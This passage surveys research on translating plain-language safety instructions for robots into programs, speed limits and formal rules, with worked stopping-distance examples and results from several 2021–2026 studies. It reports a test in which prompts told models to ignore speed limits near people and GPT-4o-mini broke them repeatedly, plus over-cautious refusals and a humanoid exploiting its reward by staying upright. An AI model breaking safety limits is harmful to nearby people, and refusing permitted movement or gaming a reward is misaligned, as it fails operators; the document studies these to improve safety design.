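An early version of this approach still relied on people for much of the background knowledge. In *Hierarchical Control of Situated Agents through Natural Language*, Zhou, Yin and Neubig (2021) called their method "procedures as programs". One of them spent about two hours writing ten household procedures in Python. The procedure for picking up an object, for example, first opens the cupboard if it is closed. A neural network then translated commands such as "heat an egg" into calls to these procedures. In simulated rooms not used in training, the agent completed 11.7 per cent of its tasks, compared with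 5.6 per cent for a network that chose one basic action at a time.

In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write the procedures too. Their prompt listed the functions for detecting and moving objects and gave a few examples of commands with matching code. The model filled in many details that nobody had defined. It took "sea-colored block" to mean the blue one, and when told to repeat a movement "but faster", it raised the speed setting from 0.1 to 0.2.

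Liang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm with coloured blocks and bowls, running 50 trials per task. They compared it with CLIPort, a system trained on 30,000 demonstrations, and with a language model that planned in words instead of code. On multi-step tasks with unfamiliar commands and objects, the written programs succeeded 80 per cent of the time, the planner 64 per cent and CLIPort 0 per cent. On familiar tasks that needed precise positions, CLIPort succeeded 97 per cent of the time and the written programs 89 per cent.

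Before running a program, the system searched the code for import statements and a few other risky constructs. These checks didn't cover how the arm would move, and Liang and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell in advance whether a program would be correct.

### An instruction in the prompt or a program written beforehand

Designers can also skip the translation by putting "never move fast near people" in the model's prompt and letting the model choose every action. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a spectrum from this arrangement to one in which the model writes a program that chooses the actions. The program still exists after the run, so a designer can store it, compare it with an earlier version and edit the routine that failed.

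*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) measured how well models follow safety rules left in a prompt. One rule limited a humanoid robot to 30 per cent of its top speed when a person was less than 1 metre away, and another stopped it at less than half a metre. Each of four models went through ten sessions of 100 commands, some of which told the model to ignore the speed limit. The tests used only text, with made-up sensor readings, and a program checked each response against the rules.

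Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely or never broke the rules, while GPT-4o-mini broke them up to 13 times in a session. Some responses were too cautious, such as refusing to move at all when the rule allowed slow movement. Only Gemini consistently reduced the speed to the limit instead. These are small models, and stronger ones may do better.

The more troubling result for a designer is that shortening the conversation history raised GPT-4o-mini's average violations from 3.8 to 7.2 a session, even though the safety rules stayed the same. A compiled speed limit doesn't depend on the conversation history.

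Bajrami and colleagues also give the best reason to keep a model involved. Some instructions, such as "do not hand the tool blade-first" or "pause if the operator appears distracted", don't correspond to any single sensor reading. They suggest leaving such judgements to the model and enforcing the numerical limits with an ordinary program.

Time is another reason to translate beforehand. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a language model write complete controllers for video games and simulated robots. After each game, the model received a record of play and the score, and revised the program. Once the program was finished, it ran without the model. This is how it compared with other methods at Pong, in which each player tries to hit a ball past the other:

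| Method | What happens at each decision | Time per action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | A language model chooses the action | 1.29 seconds | −17 |
| WorldCoder | A planner searches a model of the game that a language model wrote | 46 milliseconds | −19 |
| PPO, a standard learning method | A trained neural network chooses the action | 76.5 microseconds | Above 18, after 20 million steps of play |
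| Code to Control | The written program runs | 11.4 microseconds | 18 |

A robot moving at 1 metre a second would travel 1.29 metres during a single ReAct decision.

The best Pong program came from a small edit. An earlier version moved the paddle towards the ball's current position, and the paddle kept arriving late. The model changed the target to where the ball would be five steps later and made the paddle follow it more closely, and the score rose from −8 to 18. Many other edits made the programs worse. Across six games, 72 per cent of the episodes scored below the best program so far, so the system had to keep a copy of that program.

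The numbers in a program can also change while its structure stays the same, as in Gordon and Subramanian's parametric designs. Ahmed and colleagues altered the physics of Flappy Bird, a game about flying through gaps between pipes. In five cases, the changes stopped a finished program from surviving to the end of the test. Refitting only the program's numbers restored full survival in three of those cases. When gravity pulled upwards, no choice of numbers worked because the program needed different logic.

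These results show that written programs can be fast and effective, but they don't show that the programs follow advice, because Ahmed and colleagues judged them by score. One simulated humanoid earned a return of 473 even though it typically finished 0.44 metres behind its starting point, because the task rewarded it for every step it stayed upright.

*HuGo* (2026) applies the idea to humanoid robots whose tasks are described in ordinary language. The prompt also gives the robot's dimensions, its observations and the limits on its commands. The resulting program can store information between steps, so it could account for a person who has just walked out of view.

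### From "never move fast near people" to a speed limit

The following example uses an imaginary robot with a top speed of 1 metre per second. It brakes at 1.25 metres per second squared, takes 0.2 seconds to process a camera image and react, and can measure the distance to the nearest person.

Suppose a language model translates the instruction as "if the nearest person is less than 1 metre away, limit the speed to 0.3 metres per second". The rule correctly pairs a sensor condition with a limit on an action, but its plausible numbers come from patterns in the model's training text, which contains nothing about this robot's brakes.

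"Near" should get its number from the distance the robot needs to stop. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, used a language model at the design stage to turn a machinery safety standard into a condition of this kind:

d ≥ v × T + b

Here *d* is the distance between the robot and the person, *v* the maximum speed at which they can approach each other, *T* the delay before the robot reacts, and *b* a margin for braking, such as 1.5 times the braking distance. Engineers verify the condition, and an ordinary program applies it while the robot works.

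If a person walks towards the imaginary robot at 1.5 metres a second, the gap between them closes at up to 2.5 metres a second. The robot needs 0.4 metres to brake from full speed, so the margin is 0.6 metres. The formula gives 2.5 × 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.1 metres, so the model's 1 metre looks nearly right.

A careful reviewer would reject both figures. The robot takes 0.8 seconds to brake, and in that time the person can walk another 1.2 metres, twice the whole margin. The formula may be adequate for a machine that stops almost instantly, but not for this one. As *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains, the usual safety filters assume that the person keeps moving until the robot has stopped completely. On that assumption, the distances are:

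| Robot's speed | Both, during the delay | Robot, while braking | Person, while the robot brakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.50 m | 0.40 m | 1.20 m | 2.10 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.36 m | 0.04 m | 0.36 m | 0.76 m |

"Fast" gets its number from the same calculation. With a person 1 metre away, 0.3 metres a second is slow enough and full speed is far too fast. After adding some room for error, the reviewer might settle on this rule:

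| Nearest person | Speed limit |
|---|---|
| More than 2.5 m away | 1 m/s |
| 1 to 2.5 m away | 0.3 m/s |
| Less than 1 m away | Stop |

Huang and colleagues divide the space around their robot into three similar zones. The last row adds a stop that wasn't in the original instruction, so the reviewer should ask the adviser about it. The reviewer also has to settle whether the distance is measured from the robot's body or its outstretched arm, and what happens if the camera fails. Because the adviser said "never", the rule should override the robot's other rules.

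The designer next simulates people approaching the robot at different speeds. Someone running at 3 metres a second will collide with the robot before it has stopped, so it would have to start reacting when the runner is 3.6 metres away. Simulating a busy corridor would show how much the rule slows the robot. If somebody is always within 2.5 metres, a 30-metre trip takes at least 100 seconds instead of 30. The designer and the adviser can then decide whether to plan for runners, knowing that a larger distance would slow the robot more often.

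During execution, the robot compares the measured distance with two thresholds and reduces any speed command that exceeds the limit, without calling the language model.

### How accurately models translate safety rules

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language for rules like this one. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the intervention to make. Before a robot pours a liquid, one rule checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants, and stops the robot if it isn't. Checking the conditions took the robot about a millisecond on average.

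Wang and colleagues first wrote the rules by hand and then had OpenAI's model o1 write them from descriptions of the risks or laws. They tested both kinds on agents that run computer code, handle household objects and drive cars:

| Agent | Risky cases | Rules written by hand | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | Intercepted over 90% | Intercepted 87.26% |
| Household robot | 250 | Prevented every hazardous action | Precision 95.56%, recall 70.96% |
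| Car | 8 | Prevented all 8 violations | Prevented 5 |

For the first two agents, a tenth of the cases served as examples in o1's prompt and the rest were used for testing. Precision is the share of blocked actions that were unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe actions that the rules blocked. A recall of 70.96 per cent means the rules missed about 29 unsafe actions in 100. Wang and colleagues also describe 95.56 per cent as the share of risky cases the rules caught. This doesn't fit that recall, so the household result is uncertain.

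Their examples of bad translations are more useful to a reviewer than the averages:

| Requirement | What o1's rule did |
|---|---|
| Don't pour liquids where this is unsafe | Banned all pouring, including watering plants |
| Drive no faster than 30 km/h in fog or rain | Applied the limit only in the fast lane |
| Avoid collisions | Stopped the car suddenly when an obstacle was within 5 metres |
| Don't heat unsuitable objects on the stove | Failed to treat a kettle full of wine as unsuitable |

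Someone who knows the requirement could find the first two faults by reading the rule. The third is a matter of driving practice. The hand-written rule acted at 10 metres and adjusted the car's following and yielding distances. A reader will probably miss the fourth fault, an omission, unless someone thinks of wine.

Restricting what the model can write may help. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) translates written laboratory safety rules by having a model fill in a form with the type of hazard, the substances, the robot actions concerned, the condition, the severity and the response. A compiler then selects a ready-made check for that type of hazard, or rejects the rule if it has no suitable check.

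Five people reviewed the correct answers for 203 rules and their paraphrases. When the test rules came from a kind of source that was absent from training, the best version of the system reproduced the condition exactly only 23.1 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues also replayed 70 unsafe laboratory scenarios and 30 safe ones:

| Source of the checks | Unsafe scenarios caught, out of 70 | False alarms, out of 30 |
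|---|---|---|
| Simple text matching | 34 | 9 |
| Trained language model | 41 | 7 |
| Correct answers from the reviewers | 54 | 4 |

Translation errors therefore account for 13 of the model's 29 misses. The other 16 scenarios needed kinds of check that the system didn't have, such as checks for reactions that give off heat, so even a perfect translation would have missed them.

The model caught almost the same share of unsafe scenarios when trained on other kinds of source, but its conditions were much less accurate. Yang and colleagues explain that once the model identifies the right actions and substances, the ready-made check supplies much of the rest. This would help less with a speed limit near people, because safety there depends on the numbers.

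Other researchers translate instructions into linear temporal logic so that designers can use its existing synthesis and checking tools. The speed instruction becomes □(near → ¬fast). Replacing → with ∧ is a small error, but the resulting formula, □(near ∧ ¬fast), would require the robot to be slow and to have a person near it at all times. Synthesis would probably expose this mistake, because the robot can't stop people from walking away.

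Three results show different ways to make such translations more dependable:

- Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, let the user set a target success rate. The system builds a formula by answering a series of questions, and when its model isn't sure enough of an answer, it consults a second model and then, if necessary, the user. They report that it reaches the target on new commands. At a target of 95 per cent, up to one formula in 20 could still be wrong.
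- Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, replaced the text-writing model with a classifier that picks from fixed answers. On three benchmarks it was at least as accurate as the best language models that can run locally, and it used as little as a tenth of the time and energy.
- SELP, a system that Bajrami and colleagues discuss, turns safety instructions into formulas and prevents a language model from writing plans that violate them. In simulated drone flights, 95.2 per cent of its plans were safe, against 37.6 per cent for GPT-4 without the formulas.

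Even a correct formula leaves "near" and "fast" undefined. Someone has to connect each word to a sensor reading or a speed, and a translator can get a perfect score on a benchmark of formulas without doing this.

### A wrong rule or a wrong reading

Suppose the robot drives past someone at full speed. The translation may be wrong, for example because the rule measures distance from the robot's centre and ignores its arm. Or the rule may be right and the camera may have mistaken a crouching person for a box, in which case correcting the rule won't help.

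Zhou and colleagues separated these errors in their household tasks. The network chose the right procedure 80 per cent of the time. They examined 50 failures in which the procedure was right. In 18 of them, the components that report on the surroundings made a mistake, and in 26 the agent went to a bad position for reaching the object. Replacing the agent's object recognition with perfect information about where each object was raised the success rate in unfamiliar rooms from 11.7 to 51.3 per cent.

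The LabGuard scenarios don't test for the second kind of error, because the simulator supplies the contents and temperature of every container. Most other checks before use have the same blind spot:

| Check | Finds a mistranslated rule? | Finds a misread situation? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the rule with the instruction | Yes, if the fault is visible in the text | No |
| Searching for conflicts, or trying to synthesize a controller | Only if the rule clashes with another or can't be satisfied | No |
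| Simulation with exact positions | Yes, if a run includes the right case | No |
| Testing the detector on recordings in which people have marked everyone present | No | Yes, for situations like those recorded |
| Stopping when the camera disconnects | No | Only a total loss of the image |
| Trials on the robot, with independent measurements | Yes | Yes |

Bajrami and colleagues include the rule about a disconnected camera, but their distance rules depend on the same camera, so a false reading from a working camera could still mislead the robot. Huang and colleagues run two computers in parallel so that one can take over if the other fails, but if both use the same detector, both may miss the same crouching person.

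After a trial, a log of the readings and actions can show which error occurred. Suppose the person was half a metre away and the log records full speed. If the logged distance is half a metre, the rule or the program that applied it is at fault. If the logged distance is 3 metres, the robot followed the rule correctly on a false reading.

A rule with a wide safety margin can hide a perception error. If the detector always overestimates distances by 0.4 metres, a robot with a 2.5-metre threshold slows down when a person is really 2.1 metres away, which is just far enough to stop in time. If a designer later lowers the threshold to 2.1 metres to save time, the robot would slow down at 1.7 metres, too late to stop before a walking person reaches it.
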